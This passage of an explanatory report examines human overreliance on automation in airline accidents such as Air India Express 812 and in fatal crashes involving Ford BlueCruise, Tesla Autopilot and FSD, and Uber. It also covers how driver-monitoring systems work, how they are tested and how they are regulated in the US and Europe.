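KNKT does not list automation as a contributing factor, and the autopilot worked as it should. It kept the aircraft level and under control, but it also let the flight continue so smoothly that nothing woke the pilots. A co-pilot flying by hand might have stayed awake longer, though falling asleep would then have been far more dangerous.

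### Air India Express 812

The captain of a Boeing 737 from Dubai to Mangalore also slept during the cruise but woke in time for the landing. On 22 May 2010 the aircraft ran off the end of Mangalore's hilltop runway and into a ravine, killing 158 of the 166 people on board.

The cockpit recorder picked up snoring, and The Hindu reports that the captain slept for an hour and 40 minutes, waking about 25 minutes before the end of the flight. *Fatal Persistence* (Lacagnina, 2011) reports that a radar was out of service, so controllers cleared the aircraft to descend later than usual, and it arrived far too high. The co-pilot called three times for the captain to abandon the landing, and the ground proximity warning system sounded repeatedly, but the captain instead descended at nearly 4,000 feet a minute.

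According to Aviation Week's *Human factors to blame for fatal crash of Air India Express flight*, the aircraft crossed the start of the runway at 200 feet instead of 50 and touched down with only 860 metres left. The captain deployed the thrust reversers, which help an aircraft slow down, and then tried to take off again. He died in the crash, but he may have believed until moments before the attempt that he could still save the landing.

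The Court of Inquiry identified the direct cause as the captain's failure to abandon the approach. It treated his long sleep as a contributing factor that might have impaired his judgement through sleep inertia. He had been awake longer than the recovery time in European guidance on controlled rest, but he had slept more than twice the maximum it recommends, so he could plausibly still have been groggy. It is hard to establish more than this, because rested crews also continue unstable approaches and the court could not test how he would have behaved without the nap.

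In the Mangalore crash, the captain overrode a correct warning from the aircraft's warning system, so overreliance on automation does not explain the accident. The co-pilot also judged the situation correctly but did not take control. The airline allowed only captains to land at Mangalore, which may have made it harder for him to take over.

### Causes, contributing factors and background

The investigators gave overreliance, fatigue and training different weight in each case.

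| Flight | Overreliance | Fatigue | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Background: crews normally trust the automation during cruise | Not assessable | Listed among the factors that explain the accident |
| Asiana 214 | One reason for the poor speed monitoring, which was part of the probable cause | Contributing factor | Contributing factor |
| Batik Air 6723 | Not listed | Contributing factor | Poor guidance on managing fatigue contributed |
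| Air India Express 812 | Not listed | Contributing factor, as possible sleep inertia | Not listed, though poor crew coordination contributed |

Investigation agencies classify causes and contributing factors differently. The NTSB separates a probable cause from contributing factors. KNKT lists contributing factors in the order they occurred, without ranking them. BEA describes a chain of events and then the factors that may explain it. Adding up these labels across agencies would therefore be a poor way to measure how often overreliance on automation causes accidents.

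Even a single agency has to make debatable choices about how to classify accidents. Gawron uses the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami as an example of distraction. The crew were trying to fix a landing gear light and did not notice that the autopilot was no longer holding their altitude. An investigator could just as reasonably say the crew relied too much on the autopilot.

### The FAA working group

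Four cases are too few to show how common these problems are. In 2013 a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots' representatives and researchers tried to find out for the FAA. Its report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, drew on 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 confidential incident reports, and what trained observers saw from the cockpit on more than 9,000 ordinary flights.

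The Associated Press reported at the time that pilots had trouble flying by hand, or made mistakes with the automated controls, in more than 60% of the accidents and 30% of the major incidents. These figures combine the two problems, so they don't show which was more common. The working group concluded that pilots still confused autopilot modes and made errors programming the flight management system. It also found that pilots "sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene".

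The observed flights are valuable because nobody selected them for having gone wrong. They let the group see how often crews make and then correct such errors, and the group concluded that pilots frequently deal with risks before they become serious. However, an observer can change how a crew behaves. BEA makes this point about inspections of Air France, whose crews knew what inspectors expected and generally provided it. An observer who promises confidentiality probably has less effect, but pilots are still unlikely to doze off or ignore the instruments while someone is watching.

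Regulators have since acted on the group's concerns, though in 2016 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA still lacked a good enough way to assess whether pilots could fly manually or monitor the flightpath. Since 2019, U.S. airlines have had to give pilots simulator practice in flying by hand without reliable airspeed and in recovering from a full stall, the two tasks the crew of Air France 447 failed at. The FAA's 2022 guidance on flightpath management covers manual flying and monitoring in more detail.

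### Hindsight and missing evidence

Accident investigators always know how the flight ended, so hindsight bias can affect how they judge a crew's decisions. Anyone who reads the Air France timeline, for example, knows that the aircraft was stalling, which makes each of the crew's actions look like a refusal to see the obvious. In an experiment by Baruch Fischhoff (1975), people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war. Those who were told how it ended judged that outcome to have been more likely beforehand than people who were not told, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

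BEA tried to correct for this by asking whether another crew would have responded the same way. It examined reports from 17 other flights that had lost airspeed readings in similar conditions. Those crews also rarely used the correct procedure, and many did not believe the stall warning. These two failures therefore can't explain why Air France 447 crashed when the others did not. A better explanation is that its crew pulled the nose up for so long. BEA thought surprise could account for the first pull, but could only suggest possible reasons for the rest, such as a wish to climb out of the cloud.

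Investigations also leave out most of the flights on which automation prevented an accident. If an autopilot keeps an aircraft steady while an exhausted crew struggles to concentrate, and everyone lands safely, usually nobody investigates. The Batik Air flight is a rare exception, because the aircraft went so far off course that controllers noticed. Neither pilot filed a fatigue report. If the autopilot had been following the planned route and the captain had woken ten minutes after his colleague fell asleep, probably nobody else would have known that both pilots had been asleep at once.

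Fatigue is especially easy to miss because it leaves no trace in wreckage. In the Batik Air case, investigators learned about the pilots' sleep mainly because both survived. The Air India Express inquiry had a recording of snoring. BEA had neither source of information, so its failure to find signs of fatigue is weak evidence that the Air France crew were rested. Finding that a crew was tired also does not prove that tiredness caused their errors, since many pilots on night flights are sleepy and land without trouble.

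### The long fall in airline accident rates

Flying became much safer during the decades when cockpits became more automated. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated the risk of death per passenger boarding for commercial flights worldwide.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
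| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39 between the first period and the last. The most recent figure includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which faulty automation played a central part. Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, said that the Asiana crew had "over-relied on automated systems", but also that automation had made aviation safer, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014).

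He is probably right, but the trend can't show how much of the improvement came from automation. Engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control, simulators and crew training all improved over the same period. Airliners with flight management computers and electronic displays became common during the 1980s and 1990s, but the risk had already halved by then and kept falling at a broadly similar pace. Some of the most useful automation, such as ground proximity systems, only warns pilots and leaves the flying to them.

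The fall in accidents also affects how to interpret the working group's percentages. Suppose there are 100 accidents per 100 million flights, and overreliance plays a part in two. If automation and other improvements then cut the total to ten, while accidents involving overreliance rise to four, their share increases from 2% to 40%. Flying would be ten times safer, but overreliance would be twice as dangerous and would deserve far more attention from investigators.

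## Road crash investigations

A car leaves investigators much less evidence than an airliner does. American rules don't require a car to record whether its automation was on, so investigators depend on what the manufacturer chose to store. In March 2026 the NTSB reported on two fatal crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free BlueCruise mode, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. Ford's equipment had stored a few seconds of data from before each impact, including a camera-based estimate of where the driver was looking. The police and the NTSB could not have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help in decoding the data.

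### San Antonio

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, the Ford's driver was on Interstate 10, following the navigation screen's directions to a charging station. A Honda was stopped in his lane. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, but the NTSB could not determine why he had stopped.

The Ford's driver had plenty of time to react. The road was straight and lit, traffic was light, and the Honda was in view from about 400 metres away, or 12 seconds at the Ford's 74.7 mph. If he had braked hard (7 m/s²) at any point in the first nine seconds, he would have stopped in time. A driver ahead of him had avoided the Honda by quickly changing lanes.

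The Ford's camera recorded where he looked during the last five seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Looking at | Duration | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 1.4 s | 47 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 1.6 s | 53 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 1.0 s | 33 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

The driver looked at the road for a total of one second, yet the monitoring system rated him as attentive. A single 0.2-second reading of eyes on the road resets the system's five-second alert timer. In this case, the timer reached 1.4 seconds, then 1.6, then 1.0. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five for the whole journey without getting an alert.

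A five-second alert based on total time looking away would not have sounded either, because the glances in the table add up to only four seconds. But the driver had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after looking away for at least five seconds, and the NTSB calculated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. When the second alert sounded, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and he still had more than five seconds to start braking.

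During the driver's first 0.4-second glance, the Honda would have appeared to grow by only about an eighth, which gave him little sign that it was stationary. People are also more likely to miss hazards they do not expect. In an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe that the NTSB cites, people who briefly viewed driving scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one. A driver on a quiet motorway has even less reason to expect a stopped car.

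The NTSB found no evidence that the driver was fatigued, although he could look sleepy in a photograph that the system took two seconds before impact. His head was on or near the headrest, his left eye appeared closed and his right eye was partly open. The gaze data show that he was looking at the screen at that moment, and people looking down can appear to have their eyes closed. If he had been drowsy, the car would have had little chance of detecting it, because Ford's separate drowsiness feature relies on how a person steers and works only when the person is steering.

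### Philadelphia

At 3:16 am on 3 March 2024, a Ford travelling at 72.4 mph on Interstate 95 hit a Hyundai Elantra whose driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota Prius in the left lane to help its driver. Both men were killed. Roadworks had reduced the speed limit to 45 mph. The Ford's driver, a 23-year-old woman, had been drinking, and the NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, though the blood test could not show how recently.

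According to the monitoring system, she looked at the road for all of the last five seconds. But its photograph from two seconds before impact shows her left hand holding a dark, rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. In November 2024, investigators put a man of similar height in another Mach-E and had him hold a phone in the same place. When he looked at the phone, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera is on the steering column and can't see an object between the wheel and the windscreen.

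The Elantra would have been visible from at least 160 metres away, unless traffic blocked the view. At 71 mph the driver would have covered that distance in about 5 seconds, compared with 7.9 seconds at the 45 mph speed limit. A faster car also takes longer to stop, which leaves even less time to react. With the same hard braking as before, a driver at 45 mph could have waited 6.5 seconds before braking and still stopped in time. At 71 mph she had only 2.8 seconds, about the average takeover time in experiments with sober people.

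A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars and may have hidden them from the Ford's driver until late, leaving her even less time to react. If so, the crash resembled Volvo's test track experiment, in which drivers hit an object that had been hidden behind the vehicle in front. The NTSB could not tell when the Genesis changed lanes, because the Ford had stored only two seconds of data about the traffic ahead.

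### Why automatic braking did not act

Both Fords were going faster than 65 mph, the speed above which their adaptive cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles. But according to the owner's manual, automatic emergency braking can detect stationary vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum, though it may perform worse at night.

The system uses its camera and radar together to rate its confidence that a hazard is real from 0 to 5, and it brakes only at 5. The data from Philadelphia show that it was far from braking.

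| Time before impact | What the system recorded |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | A moving vehicle ahead and to the right, probably the Genesis |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | No vehicle ahead |
| 0.4 s | A stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with confidence 0 |
| Last 0.2 s | A request for a collision warning, too late to help |

The camera never identified a threat, although in a picture it took one second before impact, a person can make out the Elantra and what looks like someone standing beside it. The NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds came from the radar alone. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well but is less reliable for stationary ones, so this signal may not have been enough to trigger emergency braking.

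In San Antonio, the module that should have stored the sensor data recorded nothing about the crash, so nobody knows what the sensors detected. Other data show only that the driver had not switched off emergency braking and that the car never triggered it.

The Mach-E had done well in safety tests, but at much lower speeds. When it went on sale, American tests of emergency braking for a stopped car went up to 25 mph and European ones to about 50 mph, so good results were no evidence that the car would brake at 72 mph in the dark.

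A new federal standard covers both crashes more directly. From September 2029, most new cars will have to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. They will also have to brake at speeds up to about 90 mph, but the standard does not specify by how much. The NTSB calculated that if a car at 74 mph started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to research by Doecke and colleagues, slowing to that speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

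### How the NTSB inferred overreliance

In the San Antonio case, the NTSB first ruled out other explanations, such as bad weather, a mechanical fault or the Ford driver's intoxication. It then argued from the lighting and the long view of the Honda that an attentive driver could have reacted, and used the gaze data to show that the Ford's driver was not attentive. It attributed his inattention to overreliance because he had kept looking away after two alerts even though he seemed to understand BlueCruise. He had bought the car new, driven it almost 12,000 miles and shown in conversation with Ford that he knew the system.

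The evidence that the driver was distracted is strong, but it is less certain that BlueCruise led to the distraction. People also stare at navigation screens when they are steering. To show that BlueCruise changed this driver's behaviour, investigators would need to compare his glances with and without it, but the module that stores detailed gaze data records only when BlueCruise is on. The driver told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", and he declined an NTSB interview through his lawyer.

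BlueCruise at least made it easier for him to look away from the road. Someone steering by hand at 75 mph would probably drift out of the lane if they took only brief glances at the road for half a minute. That supports the conclusion that he was relying on the automation to keep the car in its lane, but it doesn't show that he expected it to stop for the Honda. The NTSB's reasoning is also somewhat circular, a flaw Dekker and Hollnagel criticise in explanations based on complacency. The NTSB defines overreliance partly as failing to monitor the automation properly, so overreliance can't also explain why he failed to monitor it.

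The evidence for overreliance is weaker in the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB could not interview the driver, examine her phone or find out how well she knew BlueCruise. It inferred overreliance from an alert 26 seconds before the crash and from the way she probably held the phone, at the top of the wheel, which avoided further alerts. But a drunk driver might hold a phone there in any car because it is easy to see. The final report attributes her disengagement "at least partially" to overreliance and complacency. The NTSB's press release (2026) omits this qualification and says that overreliance contributed to both crashes.

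### Drivers, Ford and regulators

The NTSB divided responsibility as follows.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's driver | Probable cause: distraction stemming from overreliance | Probable cause: alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis, and distraction stemming from overreliance and misuse. Speeding contributed |
| Ford | Contributing: the car could not detect and respond to the Honda | Contributing: BlueCruise allowed excessive speed |
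| Other road users | Contributing: the Honda was in the lane, perhaps because its driver was drunk | None |
| Regulators | Criticised, but not listed as a cause | Criticised, but not listed as a cause |

The criticism of Ford over speed concerns an optional form of cruise control that reads speed limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. BlueCruise works without it, and the Philadelphia driver apparently had it off. Even if she had used it, she could have set it to allow 20 mph over the limit, so the Ford could still have been doing 65 mph in the roadworks. Drivers can also use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off. Neither driver had done this, but the NTSB objected that switching it off removes a layer of protection when drivers may be paying less attention.

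Ford had also built in some of the safeguards the NTSB had asked other carmakers for, such as limiting hands-free mode to approved highways and using a camera to track the driver's eyes. BlueCruise had rated well against rival systems. These crashes therefore can't be blamed on an unusually careless design.

In the Ford report, the NTSB criticised the regulator, NHTSA, in its findings but did not list the agency's inaction as a contributing factor. It found that the lack of federal guidance has led to "safety-critical design gaps". After a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry at Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, the NTSB did list as a contributing factor NHTSA's failure to check that carmakers restricted such systems to suitable conditions.

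### Williston, Mountain View and Tempe

The NTSB found overreliance on automation in several Tesla crashes. The first was near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when a Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. According to the NTSB, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

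In March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane at Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The driver, who had been playing a game on his phone, died. Autopilot steered the car into danger, whereas the automation in the Ford crashes failed to respond to an existing danger. An attentive driver would have had to notice the steering error and correct it within seconds.

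Five days earlier, an Uber test car had killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car to drive itself and paid an operator to sit behind the wheel and step in if it made a mistake. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The operator had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show and looked up too late to prevent the crash.

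The Tempe crash shows that paying someone to monitor an automated car does not guarantee that they will do so, though a well-supervised professional might not have failed. Uber had recently reduced the crew from two people to one, and its managers could review video of operators but rarely did. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak oversight and its failure to address complacency among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

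### Recommendations and responses

The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. Its report on the Ford crashes reviews what happened to some of its earlier recommendations.

| Number issued in | Addressed to | Recommendation | Outcome by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Department of Transportation and NHTSA | Define what automation data cars should record, and make carmakers record and report it | Closed as unacceptable and replaced |
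| 2017 | Six carmakers | Find a better way to check driver engagement than steering force | Acceptable response from five, unacceptable from one |
| 2020 | NHTSA | Develop standards for driver monitoring and require cars to meet them | Research but no rule, and replaced |
| 2020 | SAE International | Help to develop those standards | Closed after no response |
| 2022 | NHTSA | Require technology that detects drunk drivers | No rule, and repeated |

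The first of these was the most clearly neglected. In 2024 NHTSA planned to start work on a rule that would require cars to record more data about partial automation, but dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union has required new car models to record the state of their safety systems since July 2022. If the United States had required the same, investigators might have learned what the Ford's sensors detected in San Antonio.

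Congress required a rule on technology to prevent drunk driving by November 2024, and NHTSA missed that deadline too. The technology might have stopped the Philadelphia driver from setting off and, in the other crash, the Honda's driver from reaching the interstate.

Tesla is the carmaker with the unacceptable response. In February 2020, more than two years after the request, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt complained that Tesla was the only one of the six carmakers that had not replied.

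The NTSB made six new recommendations in March 2026. It asked NHTSA to require automatic crash notification, fuller data recording and better driver monitoring. It asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and set tighter limits on speeding. The requests to Ford cover only new vehicles, not the Mach-Es already on the road.

In its last recommendation, the NTSB asks the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing partial automation, including designs that keep drivers involved without relying on alerts. The NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura on steering that yields easily to the driver's hands. Such a system centers the car less precisely in the lane, and because drivers can feel this, they are more likely to stay engaged. This approach can't help in hands-free mode, which both Fords were using.

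### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

In a separate federal investigation, NHTSA is examining whether Tesla's FSD gives drivers enough warning when its view of the road is impaired. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes and raised it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. This more serious stage could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars, according to Newsday (2026).

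NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, so FSD relies on cameras, which sun glare, fog and dust can partly blind. The software is supposed to detect this and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to do so or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's records also revealed further crashes in similar conditions in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

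Such a failure could mislead even a conscientious driver. Drivers can see glare or fog, but not how much it impairs the cameras. If they know that the car is supposed to warn them, they may take the lack of a warning to mean that the cameras are working. This would be a form of automation bias, and it could affect a driver who is watching the road.

Tesla began developing an improved detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to NHTSA, Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. Newsday instead reports Tesla as saying that the update would have prevented those three. Tesla's analysis implies that the update would probably not have changed the other six. Nine is likely an undercount, because problems with Tesla's internal data made it hard to identify all the relevant crashes.

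In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 more requests for information, due by 12 August, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on an Electrek article. NHTSA wanted records related to an internal document about the value of radar, which could show whether Tesla knew about the cameras' weaknesses. It also asked about 15 marketing claims that might have exaggerated what FSD could do, and about a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. A driver who is watching the road can easily miss a silent alert.

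### The 2025 verdict against Tesla

The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law does not allow its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Courts have to decide for themselves how much responsibility a carmaker bears when a driver relies too much on its automation.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami reached a verdict in a case about a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

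Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had admitted looking for his phone, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. Lawyers for the victims argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and had let them use it on roads it was not designed for. In 2017, two years before the crash, the NTSB had asked carmakers to prevent such use. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in the way.

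The jury found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla's total of about $243 million therefore does not reflect its share of the blame.

Tesla said it would appeal and asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026. The verdict does not bind juries in other cases, but it shows that a manufacturer can be held liable even when the driver admits to being distracted.

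## Tests of and rules for driver monitoring systems

Both Fords in the fatal BlueCruise crashes had a driver monitoring system that classified the driver as attentive in the last five seconds before the crash. No such system can measure attention directly. Regulators and safety organisations have set stricter tests for these systems since the crashes, but they disagree about how long a driver may look away.

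### How the systems work

The simplest method checks for hands on the steering wheel. A torque sensor detects the small force that a hand applies to the wheel, while some cars instead have an electrical sensor that detects touch. A touch sensor can register a hand that is resting too lightly for a torque sensor to detect, but neither sensor shows where the driver is looking.

A camera aimed at the driver's face gives more direct information. Software finds the head and eyes, estimates the direction of gaze and assigns it to a zone, such as the windscreen or the centre screen. Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023) write in *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a review for the British Department for Transport, that the software may use head position if the camera can't see the eyes. Head position is less precise, because people can look down at a phone while barely moving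 their heads.

A camera can detect drowsiness by measuring how long the driver's eyelids stay closed. A cheaper method counts how often the car strays from the centre of its lane, then sounds a chime and shows a symbol, often a coffee cup, when the driver seems to need a break. This method works poorly with partial automation, because a car that steers itself stays in its lane however sleepy the driver is.

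Warnings usually start with a light or an icon. If the driver doesn't respond, the car adds a sound or a vibration, and then it intervenes. UN Regulation 79, an older international rule on steering, allowed a very slow sequence. According to Carsten and colleagues, the car had to show a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, add a sound after another 15 seconds, and switch off the assisted steering after 30 more. Switching it off is dangerous if the driver is asleep, because nobody is then steering. Many newer systems slow the car to a controlled stop instead.

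### Single long glances and repeated short ones

A monitoring system can time each glance away from the road separately, or it can add up the glances over a longer period. Ford's system only timed each glance separately. Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates the safety of new cars, requires both methods for its top ratings, according to the NTSB.

| Rule | Alert after | What resets the count |
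|---|---|---|
| Ford Mach-E (2022) | 5 seconds of continuous looking away | 0.2 seconds of looking at the road |
| Euro NCAP, single glance | 3 seconds of continuous looking away | Looking back at the road |
| Euro NCAP, repeated glances | A total of 10 seconds of looking away within 30 seconds | 2 continuous seconds of looking at the road |

If $a(u)$ is 1 when the driver is looking away at time $u$ and 0 when they are not, the rule for repeated glances triggers an alert at time $t$ when

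$$\int_{t-30}^{t} a(u)\,du \ge 10$$

unless a two-second look at the road has reset the count. Suppose a driver keeps looking at a screen for 1.5 seconds and then at the road for half a second. Ford's timer would never reach five seconds, but Euro NCAP's total would reach ten after 13 seconds.

Even under the stricter rule, a driver could look away from the road for 60% of a journey without an alert, by repeatedly looking away for three seconds and then back for two. Under Ford's rule, they could look away for 96% of it.

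The NTSB calculated that the Ford's driver in the San Antonio crash looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well above Euro NCAP's limit of ten. This figure seems slightly too high because it includes a whole glance that began before the 30-second period. That glance had already lasted five or eight seconds when it triggered an alert 29 seconds before the crash, so most of it fell outside the period. Without that part, the glances total about 10 to 13 seconds, which still reaches the limit.

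The timing of the alert matters more. Euro NCAP's total of time spent looking away resets when the driver looks at the road for two full seconds, and the NTSB had no detailed gaze data to show whether this driver did so between his long glances. If he did not, the total would have reached ten seconds between 14 and 8 seconds before the crash. Ford's second alert came 8 seconds before the crash, so Euro NCAP's rule could have triggered an alert up to six seconds earlier, or no earlier.

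Euro NCAP's three-second limit on single glances would have helped more reliably, by triggering an alert 10 or 13 seconds before the crash, about when the Honda came into view. But the driver had kept looking away after two alerts, so he might not have responded to an earlier one.

### Why eyes on the road do not prove attention

A camera can record where a driver is looking but not what the driver is thinking about. In 2005 Trent Victor and colleagues found that drivers doing a demanding listening task looked at the centre of the road ahead more than usual. A system that counted only glances away from the road would have rated these drivers as unusually attentive. Their narrower gaze could be a sign of distraction, but a driver concentrating on a difficult stretch of road may have a similarly narrow gaze.

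An object can also be between the driver and the road, as the phone probably was in Philadelphia. Euro NCAP now requires systems to detect a phone held against the upper part of the steering wheel. This requirement addresses that problem, but it would not have helped the drivers on Volvo's test track who looked straight at an obstacle and expected the car to stop.

The NTSB distinguishes deliberate misuse, such as texting, from unintended disengagement, such as mind wandering. Cameras are much better suited to detecting misuse than disengagement. Drivers can also deliberately defeat some monitoring systems.

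### Evidence that monitoring helps

The Volvo experiment and the month-long study of borrowed Teslas found that attention reminders change drivers' behaviour. But neither study compared drivers who received reminders with similar drivers who did not, so they can't show how many crashes reminders prevent.

Carsten and colleagues doubted that monitoring systems could reliably detect inattention and that British drivers would respond properly to the prompts. They based these doubts partly on interviews with the systems' suppliers. They also found that partial automation makes drivers less attentive, especially when it is hands-free. Hands-free systems were then available only in North America, where drivers are more likely to do other things at the wheel, so the effect could be smaller in Britain.

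In 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to make sure drivers paid attention when using Autopilot, according to Shepardson. The recall might have provided better evidence because it changed the warnings in cars that people already owned, so researchers could compare the same drivers before and after. Tesla has not published such a comparison, and NHTSA was still evaluating the changes about a year later, according to Munoz.

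Safety organisations have also rated the safeguards. The IIHS tests whether a system tracks the driver's eyes and head accurately, detects a phone-shaped object in the driver's hand, and resists attempts to fool it. The institute also considers how quickly warnings escalate and what the car does if the driver never responds. In its first ratings, in March 2024, it rated none of 14 partial automation systems good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

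Consumer Reports ranked Ford's BlueCruise first in 2023, but the IIHS later rated it poor. Consumer Reports also scored how well each system drove and how easy it was to use, so a car could do well overall with weaker safeguards. The NTSB sees such disagreements as a reason to establish an authoritative standard. Neither set of ratings shows whether drivers of better-rated cars crash less often.

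### How well cars detect drowsiness

Researchers can test drowsiness detectors in simulators, where a driver who falls asleep is in no danger. *Steering in a Random Forest* (McDonald et al., 2014) describes a program tested on data from 72 drivers. Using only steering movements, it predicted lane departures caused by drowsiness more accurately than PERCLOS, the standard measure of eyelid closure. The result is encouraging for ordinary cars, but the drivers were steering by hand, and partial automation would remove the steering movements the program relies on.

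The EU's minimum standard for drowsiness warnings is low. Under Regulation 2021/1341, the system should warn drivers who would rate themselves 8 or 9 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, meaning they are fighting sleep, but it can pass by detecting an average of just over 40% of such cases in tests.

Making a drowsiness detector more sensitive usually causes more false alarms, which are a bigger problem at times of day when drivers are rarely drowsy. Suppose a detector catches 80% of drowsy periods and gives false warnings in 5% of alert periods. If drivers are drowsy 1% of the time during the day, only about 14% of its daytime warnings will be correct, compared with 80% late at night if drivers are drowsy 20% of the time then. A car could therefore warn more readily at 3 am than at noon, although it would then be more likely to miss a drowsy night worker driving home in the morning.

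Few studies have measured whether these warnings prevent crashes. The insurance study of Mazdas found no further reduction in claims from them.

### European, international and American rules

European law requires some monitoring in every new car, with or without partial automation. Separate rules apply to systems that steer.

| Rule | Applies to | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU drowsiness warning | New models since 2022, all new cars since July 2024 | Warn a drowsy driver at speeds above 70 km/h |
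| EU distraction warning | New models since 2024, all new cars since July 2026 | Warn a driver who looks down for more than 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, or 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h |
| UN Regulation 171 | Level 2 systems approved under it | Monitor the driver, escalate the warnings and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond |
| Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols | Cars seeking its top ratings | Track the eyes, add up repeated glances and detect phone use |

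Euro NCAP's protocols are voluntary, but manufacturers want good ratings, and the organisation can tighten its tests without waiting for a new law.

Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems. Its basic requirement is that the driver stays engaged, so it treats monitoring as part of the automation rather than a separate feature. Later amendments are gradually allowing more hands-free driving and more manoeuvres that the car starts itself. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, opposes both. Its *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) argues that Tesla's system appears to go beyond even the next set of amendments.

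The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, European authorities approve a car before it goes on sale, while American manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator, NHTSA, checks them afterwards. NHTSA can still order a recall, but it must first establish that there is a safety defect.

NHTSA presented early results from its research on driver monitoring in November 2025 and told the NTSB that it had enough expertise to write a standard by itself. The NTSB wants that standard to require systems to do three things that Ford's did not: add up short glances, distinguish the road from a phone in front of it, and give more than one kind of alert soon enough to limit the time drivers spend looking away.

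### Europe's approval of Tesla's system

RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) for Dutch roads on 10 April 2026, the first such approval in Europe. Drivers must pass a tutorial and a quiz before using it, according to Popa. The approval relies partly on Regulation 171. Tesla also needs a special exemption because EU rules allow hands-free systems only on highways and FSD also works in cities, according to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*.

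The Dutch case for FSD Supervised depends heavily on driver monitoring. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* argues that "continuous and strict monitoring of the driver" makes FSD at least as safe as other assistance systems. This claim is more cautious than RDW's April statement, which called FSD safer.

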